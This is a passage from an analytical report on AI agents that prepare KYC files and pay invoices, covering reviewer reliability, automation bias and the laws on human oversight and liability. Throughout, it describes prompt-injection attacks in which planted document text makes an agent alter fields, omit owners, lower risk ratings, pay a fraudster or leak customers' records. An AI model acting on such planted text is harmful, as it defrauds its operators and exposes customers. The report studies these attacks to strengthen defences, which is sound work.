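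Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The discriminatory AI's advice was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. For a bank, the worrying result is that these professionals often overruled the AI, but no more often when it was discriminatory than when it was fair.

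In the closest experiment to KYC work, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students to check debt collectors' court papers. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a Californian court can rule for the collector after checking these papers against a list of legal requirements. As with a KYC file, one interested party supplies all the documents, about 55 pages per case. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement and the supporting passages.

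The AI raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%. Students using the AI caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. One requirement concerned the chain of companies that had owned the debt, which resembles tracing the owners of an applicant for a bank account. Both groups missed half of the six defects there, so the AI didn't help with the part most like the property company's file, though six defects are too few to support a broader conclusion.

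The court's own staff did worse. They spend about four minutes on each case and rejected none of 92 randomly chosen requests, although Worledge and colleagues found six that should have failed outright. The students had more time and an explicit checklist, which suggests that working conditions matter at least as much as the tool.

### Too many alerts

Money-laundering teams face a similar shortage of time. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an analyst needs 20 minutes per alert and has six productive hours a day, enough for 18 alerts. A rule-based system would raise about 533,000 alerts a day, which would take nearly 30,000 analysts. A machine-learning system set to flag only the likeliest cases would raise about 255, enough for 12 to 14 analysts. The smaller queue is manageable but leaves out much of the laundering, and nobody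 reviews cases the software doesn't flag.

Banks therefore want agents that shorten both the alert queue and the time analysts spend reading. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), three full-time analysts worked for a month on live alerts, each with an explanation written by a language model. The share of alerts that proved useful rose from 61% under the old rules to more than 89%, and the analysts said the explanations reduced their mental effort. This helps with honest mistakes and ordinary suspicious accounts, but it also means analysts form their first impression from the model's text, which an attacker may have influenced.

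Other studies of these teams have asked for their opinions. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated AI-drafted reports of suspicious activity 70% complete and estimated the time saved at 61%. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 specialists rated explanations presented as a path of connected steps above lists of features. Neither study tested whether reviewers would catch a planted error.

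### When the page looks clean

A reviewer of an attacked file has a harder job than the law students did, because the AI's mistakes in that study were accidental. An attacker chooses the mistake and may also hide the text that caused it, so that the page looks normal to the reviewer. The kind of deception determines what a careful comparison can reveal.

| Deception | Original document | Agent's record | What a comparison of the two reveals |
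|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text changes a field | 48,000 euros | 4,800 euros | The difference |
| Planted text makes the agent leave out the trust | Full ownership chart | Chain stops at the holding company | The gap, if the reviewer opens the chart |
| Planted text sways a judgement | Sale contract with an odd price | "Plausible" | Nothing, unless the reviewer judges the contract independently |
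| Forged invoice without planted text | Fraudster's account | Fraudster's account | Nothing, because the two agree |

In the first two rows, the reviewer doesn't need to find the hidden text, since its effect is visible to anyone who opens the document. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary will miss the problem in all four rows. The last row is the ordinary fraud in the FBI's figures, which a reviewer can't catch without an outside source, however carefully they read the document.

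### What could make reviewers more reliable

*Showing the evidence along with the verdict* has the best experimental support. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of the relevant passages cut the time needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) tested reports on companies that exaggerate their use of AI, with 14 analysts from two Chinese securities regulators. Those who received reports with evidence for each claim detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43.1% faster. The sample is tiny, and according to the paper, 92.9% of the analysts who received the reports found them useful. That is 13 of 14, which would leave no one for a separate control group.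 The direction of the result is still plausible.

A misled model can also mislead reviewers through the evidence it selects. In Worledge and colleagues' system, ordinary software looks up each quoted passage in the original file and discards any it can't find, so the model can't invent a quotation. It could still quote the harmless passages and leave out the trust. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) adds a statement of which missing evidence would change the recommendation. This helps when evidence is missing for innocent reasons, but a misled model would write that statement too. A fixed list of required documents, each linked to the original page, doesn't depend on the model's choice.

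*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists asking for the person's judgement first among the known remedies for automation bias, along with requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. An analyst would rate the property company before seeing the agent's rating, as in the review of closed files, so planted text couldn't influence the analyst through the agent's work. But the analyst would have to do the whole job, so a bank could do this only for its riskiest customers and a sample of the rest. Help that takes less of the analyst's time may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studied people judging answers with an AI that they knew to be right most of the time, found that it was hard to give them useful assistance.

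The four-minute reviews in Los Angeles strongly support a daily limit on each reviewer's workload, though no experiment here establishes the right number. Each case should also have a limit on submissions, because an agent under an attacker's influence can submit the same request again. If a reviewer catches 95% of bad requests, the chance that at least one gets through is 14% after three submissions and 64% after 20. In a simulation with no real people, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that human approval became less effective under repeated requests and that automatic refusal after a fixed number restored protection.

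Firms can easily measure how often reviewers overrule the agent, but the rate is easy to misread. If one file in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer overrules the agent once in 1,000 files, which is almost the same rate as a reviewer who approves everything. A high rate of overruling doesn't prove much either, as the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study showed. The court's record of no rejections was informative only because auditors had worked out how many there should have been. So where the law requires meaningful human intervention, an approval rate can't by itself establish that it took place.

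A company can add files with known errors to the review queue and count how many its reviewers catch. Unlike the overruling rate, this count compares reviewers' decisions with a known correct answer. Reviewers who expect errors will probably look harder too. A reviewer who catches all the errors in 20 test files could still be missing up to 14% of such errors, and it takes about 60 files to lower that limit to 5%. Some test files should have altered records behind normal-looking pages, because reviewers who catch obvious forgeries may still miss those. Every test file also needs a mark that the payment system recognises, so that a missed error doesn't cause a real payment.

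### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study in which KYC analysts review files prepared by an agent, some of which a planted instruction has altered. Tests of planted text usually don't include a human reviewer. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on agents that operate a computer, explicitly assumes that users delegate tasks without supervision, although in practice they might notice an attack and step in. Experiments that do include reviewers don't include an attacker.

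Such a study would be feasible with invented customers. Analysts would receive a mix of correct files, files with accidental errors, forged documents and files in which planted text had removed an owner or lowered a risk rating. One group would see only the agent's summary, a second the summary with cited passages, and a third the full originals, while a fourth would work without an agent. The analysts would work first at a comfortable pace and then at a realistic one, and the researchers would count the altered files each group caught and the honest ones it wrongly held up. To distinguish an 80% catch rate from a 60% one, each group would need to judge roughly 80 altered files, or more if each analyst judged several. With two altered files each, that is 40 analysts per group and 160 in all, more than the 66 people in Worledge and colleagues' experiment but far fewer than the 1,411 in Gaudeul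 and colleagues'.

The comparison between the first and third groups would matter most to a bank. If analysts who saw only the summary caught almost none of the altered files, their sign-off would add little protection against planted text, and the bank would have to pay analysts to read the originals.

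## What the rules require, and who answers for a skipped check

From 10 July 2027, banks in the EU will have less freedom to decide how many files their analysts look at, because software may accept or refuse a customer only if a person intervenes meaningfully. No such law applies to a manufacturer that lets an agent approve invoices, but the manufacturer usually bears the loss if the agent pays a fraudster. In the US, Britain and Singapore, the rules mostly let firms choose how much an agent may do and hold them responsible for the result.

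### May a firm skip the check?

A bank is responsible for a check its AI agent skips, just as it is for one an analyst forgets. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering, expects every country to make customer due diligence a legal duty of financial firms. A firm may rely on checks that another firm has made, but it remains responsible for them. An AI agent is even less separate from the bank than another firm would be, because the bank chose it and set its permissions.

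National laws follow this principle. The new EU rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Britain has its Money Laundering Regulations of 2017, and US banks follow rules under the Bank Secrecy Act. Singapore's Monetary Authority (MAS) is both central bank and financial supervisor. Its Notice 626 applies to banks, and separate notices apply to payment firms, according to Tookitaki's *KYC Requirements in Singapore* (2026). An earlier version of Notice 626 requires banks to exercise due diligence on their customers, the people who act for them and the owners behind them.

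The EU regulation also limits what a bank can outsource. A bank may outsource much of the work but stays fully liable for it, and it may not outsource decisions on a customer's risk profile or on whether to accept the customer. If a vendor runs the KYC agent as a service and the agent closes cases by itself, the bank could be in breach even if every decision is correct.

All of these laws let firms do less checking on low-risk customers, so a file that records fewer checks isn't a breach in itself. But the firm has to base any reduction on its own assessment of the risk, not on a claim in the applicant's documents.

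The duties are stricter because a former minister is behind the property company. For politically exposed persons and their spouses, EU and British rules require senior approval, evidence of the source of wealth and closer monitoring until at least a year after the person leaves office. By default, British law treats the country's own politicians as a lower risk. US rules impose comparable duties mainly on foreign officials' private banking accounts, so a US bank would have more discretion with a company's account.

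A false record can go uncorrected for years. The EU regulation requires banks to update high-risk files at least once a year, but allows up to five years for the others. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) also expects banks to bring existing files up to the new standard, riskiest first. If planted text has led the agent to give the property company a standard risk rating, its file will be among the last the bank reopens.

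No law requires a second manager at the manufacturer to approve a 48,000 euro invoice. The company sets that threshold itself, and the legal requirements concern only whether its controls work in general. US listed companies must maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that payments follow management's authorisation, and Singapore's Companies Act puts a similar duty on public companies. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards that follow Britain's Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their material controls were effective. Listed companies in the EU describe their controls in the annual report. A privately owned manufacturer may be subject to little more than its directors' general duties and an audit.

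A 2018 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises listed companies, suggests how a regulator might treat a false invoice paid by an AI agent. It covered nine listed companies that had together lost nearly 100 million dollars to emails from fraudsters posing as executives or suppliers. Some employees had misunderstood the approval rules or missed obvious warning signs, and a call to the real supplier or executive would have exposed the fraud. The commission brought no charges, but it warned companies to design their controls to account for this kind of deception. A company would struggle to argue that the warning doesn't apply when software reads the email.

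### May a machine decide?

Article 76(5) of the EU regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), allows firms to take decisions by automated processes, with or without AI, on three conditions:

1. The system processes only data that the firm obtained for customer due diligence.
2. A person intervenes in certain decisions: to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to increase or decrease due diligence. The law calls for "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision".
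3. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, though not a report of suspicious activity to the authorities.

The article applies to ordinary rule engines as well as language models. It requires a person's involvement even when checks are increased, which complicates the one-way rule that details from the applicant's papers may add checks but never remove them. A bank could probably let the software put the file on hold until an analyst confirms the higher level of checks.

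The property company's application shows how much the second condition achieves. If planted text leads the agent to treat the sale contract and the check on the spouse as unnecessary, the agent has reduced due diligence without human involvement, so the bank has broken the rule. The control that failed was the agent's judgement about what to request. A fixed list of documents, with an analyst's approval required for every omission, would still have worked.

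A false value is harder to deal with. If the extracted record stops at the holding company, the rule engine gives the file a standard rating, and nobody lowers the rating because it started at that level. The only decision that still needs a person is whether to accept the customer. An analyst who reads the agent's summary sees a consistent file and approves it in good faith.

The phrase about ensuring accuracy determines whether that sign-off is meaningful. An analyst can't ensure that an ownership record is accurate without opening the ownership chart or the company register, so on a natural reading, signing off the summary alone would not be enough. No court has tested this reading, because the article doesn't apply yet.

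Article 76(5) does little about misused rights, because an agent that sends out another customer's records has made no decision about the applicant. Its first condition doesn't stop the agent from reading those records either, since the bank obtained them for due diligence too.

A strict reading would also be expensive to follow. Even at the hasty pace of the court staff in Los Angeles, who spent four minutes on each file, a bank that opens 2,000 accounts a day would need about 133 hours of review daily, or 22 analysts with six productive hours each. A retail bank will therefore want to argue that a lighter review is enough for simple customers.

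The third condition conflicts with a bank's interest in revealing as little as possible about why a file failed. From July 2027, a refused applicant can ask for the reasons. The bank could name the risk factors and the missing evidence without describing the scan or comparison that exposed the planted text, though a court might find that explanation insufficient.

Technical standards may not settle what counts as meaningful human intervention. AMLA (2026) began consulting on draft due diligence standards on 9 February 2026. A&L Goodbody, an Irish law firm, gives 10 July 2026 as the deadline for sending final drafts to the European Commission, though AMLA later planned to submit them in the third quarter. They are not binding until the Commission adopts them. The recitals in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* (2026) present the standards as common parameters for due diligence measures, which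 firms adjust to each customer's risk, so a definition of human intervention would be a surprising addition.

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already gives people a right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when a contract makes the processing necessary, but the person can then demand that a human look at the case. The right belongs to individuals, so it would protect the minister's spouse as a private applicant but not the property company.

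In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract. The same logic could apply to a KYC agent's risk rating if analysts almost always follow it, although SCHUFA was a separate company from the lender. *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), by the compliance software vendor Meelo, links the ruling to a recent Dutch penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber 825 million euros for using software that shut drivers out of their accounts with no real human involvement. The case did not involve banking, but a bank whose analysts approve everything the agent proposes has reason to worry about it.

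Britain has loosened its version of these rules. Changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect on 5 February 2026, according to GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide. Firms may now fully automate significant decisions in more situations, if they inform the person affected and let them contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The old limits largely remain for sensitive data, which includes biometric data that identifies someone. An onboarding process that compares a selfie with a passport photograph might therefore still need a person, while one that relies only on documents might not.

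The US has no general federal rule requiring a person to be involved when a bank accepts a customer. Singapore's new AI guidelines, which are less binding than its notices, recommend human oversight in proportion to the risk. The same KYC agent could therefore legally open accounts by itself in some countries but need an analyst for every decision in the EU.

### How secure must the system be?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the binding rule that comes closest to addressing planted instructions. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their output by exploiting weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make the model err. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses relevant here.

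The high-risk rules will not cover most invoice and KYC agents even then. In finance, the Act classifies systems as high-risk if they judge individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Snyk's test app, which rated a bank customer's credit from an uploaded statement, would probably be high-risk if it were a real product. A system that extracts data from invoices, or one that identifies customers and rates their money-laundering risk, generally would not be.

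DORA, the EU's operational resilience law for the financial sector, matters more in practice. It has applied to banks, insurers and payment firms since January 2025, and it covers their computer systems whether or not they contain AI. Firms must limit access to data and systems to what legitimate and approved functions require. A bank that connected a document-reading agent to its whole customer database, as in TrendAI's test system, would struggle to justify that access under this rule. Limiting the connection to the current applicant's data would comply with the rule and stop the leak.

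DORA is less useful against a waived check. Firms must report major incidents, and supervisors judge these by measures such as the number of clients affected, the data lost and the cost. Giving a single applicant standard instead of enhanced due diligence would rarely reach the thresholds, even if the bank noticed. The law also doesn't apply to the manufacturer, which isn't a financial firm.

US banks long treated a 2011 text on model risk as the main guide to testing their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that text on 17 April 2026 with its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer FDIC, excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also withdraws a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering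 and sets no enforceable standards.

The guidance's definition of a model also excludes deterministic, rule-based software. The guidance therefore covers neither part of a system in which a language model reads the ownership papers and a rule engine sets the level of due diligence. Sullivan & Cromwell, a US law firm, points out that general risk management expectations still apply to the excluded tools.

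The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. Its name uses "Super Intelligence", the government's current term for AI, but it deals with the kinds of agents that banks already use. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework names prompt injection as a particular danger where agents can reach sensitive information or execute transactions. It also covers limits on permitted use and "kill switches" for agents that act incorrectly, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

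Examiners are to focus more on what a system can do than on how advanced it is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. The framework's four illustrative tiers range from tools that are under full human control and use no sensitive data to partly or fully autonomous uses with a high financial or customer impact. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) predicts closer attention to payment agents and to systems that release fraud holds. An agent that only drafts a KYC file would presumably fall in a lower tier than one that closes it, even if both ran on the same model.

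The framework also distinguishes a person who approves an action beforehand from one who watches an agent work and can step in. Either reviewer needs the expertise, information and authority to stop the action. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an approval that is little more than a click won't necessarily count as meaningful oversight. This expectation is close to the EU's standard, but a US bank that ignores it breaks no new rule. The framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

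Even so, the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination, including its use in customer verification and sanctions screening (Tolomia, 2026, citing Reuters). By October, US regulators were asking banks what limits they set on agents, whether they could audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The FDIC has since asked for comments on reforming its technology examinations (FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

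PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* summarises recommendations from the law firm Polsinelli, which include testing whether an agent's controls withstand instructions embedded in content it reads and checking whether the agent has more access than it needs. Both recommendations apply to agents that read uploaded invoices and identity documents.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published its final practices on AI on 15 October 2026. They ask firms to define in advance, based on risk, when an agent must seek human approval. For a KYC process, this could include any reduction in due diligence. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report, oversight should also depend on how autonomous and explainable the system is. The FSB's June draft, *Sound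 Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states that the board's decisions are not legally binding.

That draft had encouraged firms to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", but the final text drops the idea. This bears on the third view, which treats an agent like a clerk whom a document may deceive. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the replacement text, which warns that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The comparison with a clerk still works for controls such as separate duties, which don't depend on how anyone reasons, but it fails when a firm expects the agent to stop and ask because something on the page looks odd.

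Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for AI agents on 24 November 2026. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether the firm built it or bought it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms should be able to show that they understand how autonomous a system is and how they would control it in real time. The penalties for breaking existing rules include fines, bans on individuals and prosecution, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. An October paper, covered in National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was accountable for it, and warned against treating human oversight as a formality.

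Singapore is moving towards more specific expectations. MAS issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, which take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028. It will consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. MAS's November 2025 consultation paper named prompt injection among the new dangers (Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*). Firms will have to keep an inventory of their AI systems and match controls to each system's impact and autonomy. They are also responsible for AI software from outside suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

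### Who bears the loss?

If the manufacturer's agent pays 48,000 euros into a fraudster's account, liability under payment law depends first on whether the customer authorised the payment. The bank usually has to refund money sent by a thief who broke into the account. A customer who was tricked into sending the money usually loses it, with exceptions that mostly protect private individuals.

| Place | A manufacturer deceived into paying | A private person deceived into paying |
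|---|---|---|
| EU | Bears the loss, unless the bank failed to check the payee's name as the law requires | Mostly the same. A 2025 political deal on new payment rules adds refunds when the fraudster posed as the customer's bank |
| US | Bears the loss if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on | Gets a refund only if the payment was unauthorised |
| Britain | Bears the loss. Firms with fewer than ten staff and low turnover have the same rights as individuals | Since October 2024, can usually claim up to £85,000 for domestic transfers, and the two banks share the cost |
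| Singapore | Bears the loss | Since December 2024, banks and telecoms firms share some phishing losses, but not those from payments the customer made |

US law is especially unhelpful to a company whose agent copied a false account number, because a bank may pay by number alone if it doesn't know that the name and number on the order belong to different people. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in a 2023 case against Barclays that a bank must carry out a customer's genuine instruction even if a fraudster talked the customer into giving it.

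The manufacturer may lose more than 48,000 euros. If it did buy the goods, it generally still owes the real supplier, unless the supplier's own carelessness helped the fraudster. Paying the supplier as well would bring its total to 96,000 euros for goods worth 48,000.

These rules assume that a person or a company decides to pay, and it isn't always clear how they apply to an agent. If a company gives an agent its payment credentials, the bank will probably treat the agent's orders as the company's own. The company could argue that it authorised the agent to pay only genuine invoices, but the bank can't see that limit unless the two have agreed on it. Payment Expert (2026) reports that consent, liability and accountability remain unresolved for payments that agents initiate, and that the FCA is considering whether the rules need to change. The FCA now asks firms to consider whether to accept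 payments that agents instruct, and what liabilities would follow.

Consumers face the same problem when agents shop for them. In September 2026 six major banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). A shopping agent reads a web page written by the seller, just as a payables agent reads an invoice written by the party asking for payment. Zscaler's test, in which four models paid for a fake software licence, shows how this could lead to fraud. The missing control was a limit on whom the agent could pay. The banks have a commercial interest in who is held responsible, because they could have to refund disputed purchases.

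A company that loses money can try to recover it from the agent's vendor, but its chances depend more on the contract than on the law. The OCC's framework encourages banks to ask whether their contracts cover model errors and the resulting harm to customers, and whether vendors must announce changes to a model. Polsinelli recommends that contracts also include audit rights, notice of incidents and explicit liability for unauthorised actions. Small buyers rarely get such terms. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at roughly a year's fees, so a manufacturer that pays 12,000 euros a year under such a contract could recover at most about a quarter of the stolen 48,000 euros.

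The vendor may also argue that the customer switched off an approval step or gave the agent too much access. To answer that, the company needs the original file, the agent's settings on that day and a log that the agent couldn't edit.

Different rules apply to leaked personal data. The firm that decides why and how to process the data, called the controller, is normally primarily liable, and its vendor is only a processor. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that a processor that acts outside its authority may count as a controller and become liable itself. It is an open question whether a vendor has acted outside its authority when planted text makes its agent send out customers' records.

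Insurance may not cover losses from a skipped check. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in an American Banker opinion piece (2026), found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies left significant gaps in coverage.

A bank that waives a due diligence check may lose no money when it opens the account, but its supervisor can fine it. In July 2025 the FCA fined the app-based bank Monzo 21.1 million pounds for weak financial crime controls between 2018 and 2020. Monzo had accepted customers who gave obviously implausible addresses, including Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and the bank's own office. It had also taken on more than 34,000 high-risk customers after the FCA told it to stop.

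The Monzo case involved no hidden instruction. The check on what applicants typed failed, and comparing the addresses with an independent record would have caught the landmarks. The year before, the FCA fined Starling, another app-based bank, about 29 million pounds. Starling's automated sanctions screening had compared customers with only a fraction of the official list since 2017. Every search ran and found no match, so the bank needed to test the system with names known to be on the list.

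In both cases the FCA punished firms for systems that had been weak for several years, rather than for one employee being deceived. It would probably be more lenient with a bank that was fooled by one clever document despite sound controls. But if the bank's agent had accepted ownership records for two years without comparing any of them with a register, blaming hidden instructions would be a poor defence, because a false record without them would also have been accepted.

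### Do planted instructions need rules of their own?

Regulators mostly plan to supervise AI under existing rules. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the authority wasn't yet asking for new powers over AI and wanted to use its existing ones in full, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A review by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, reached a similar view in July, finding that the current framework is a strong foundation that needs "disciplined and progressive" adaptation, although autonomous agents will strain several parts of it, according to Freshfields (2026). The OCC also wants supervision to be technology-neutral.

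Skipped checks are a good argument for relying on general duties instead of writing rules specific to AI. The duty to know the customer doesn't depend on how the applicant deceived the bank, so a hidden instruction, a forged deed and a plain lie all lead to the same breach. A rule against particular ways of planting text would soon be out of date, because attackers change their methods. It could also lead firms to buy a scanner for hidden text and neglect to compare documents with a company register, which works against all three kinds of deception. The Monzo fine shows that a supervisor can act on general duties without mentioning AI.

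The opposing case is that those general duties leave gaps. The piece in American Banker argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many questions about agents themselves. The examiners' framework has since covered much of this, but banks don't have to follow it. In Britain, regulators are examining whether payments by agents need specific rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*. Agents are also no longer rare. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed them, though mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

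The technology-neutral rules seem sufficient to settle whether a firm may skip a check. They are much weaker at exposing skipped checks, because these often go unnoticed and, even when a bank notices one, DORA's thresholds would seldom require a report. Two narrow rules would help without prescribing any technology. One would require firms to keep the original upload together with the agent's log, and the other would require them to report attempts as well as losses.

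Britain is moving towards the second. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. If that includes cases where an analyst catches planted text in an invoice or ownership chart in time, supervisors could learn how common such documents are before a large loss occurs. The manufacturer would still have no equivalent duty, because nobody supervises its accounts payable department in this way.
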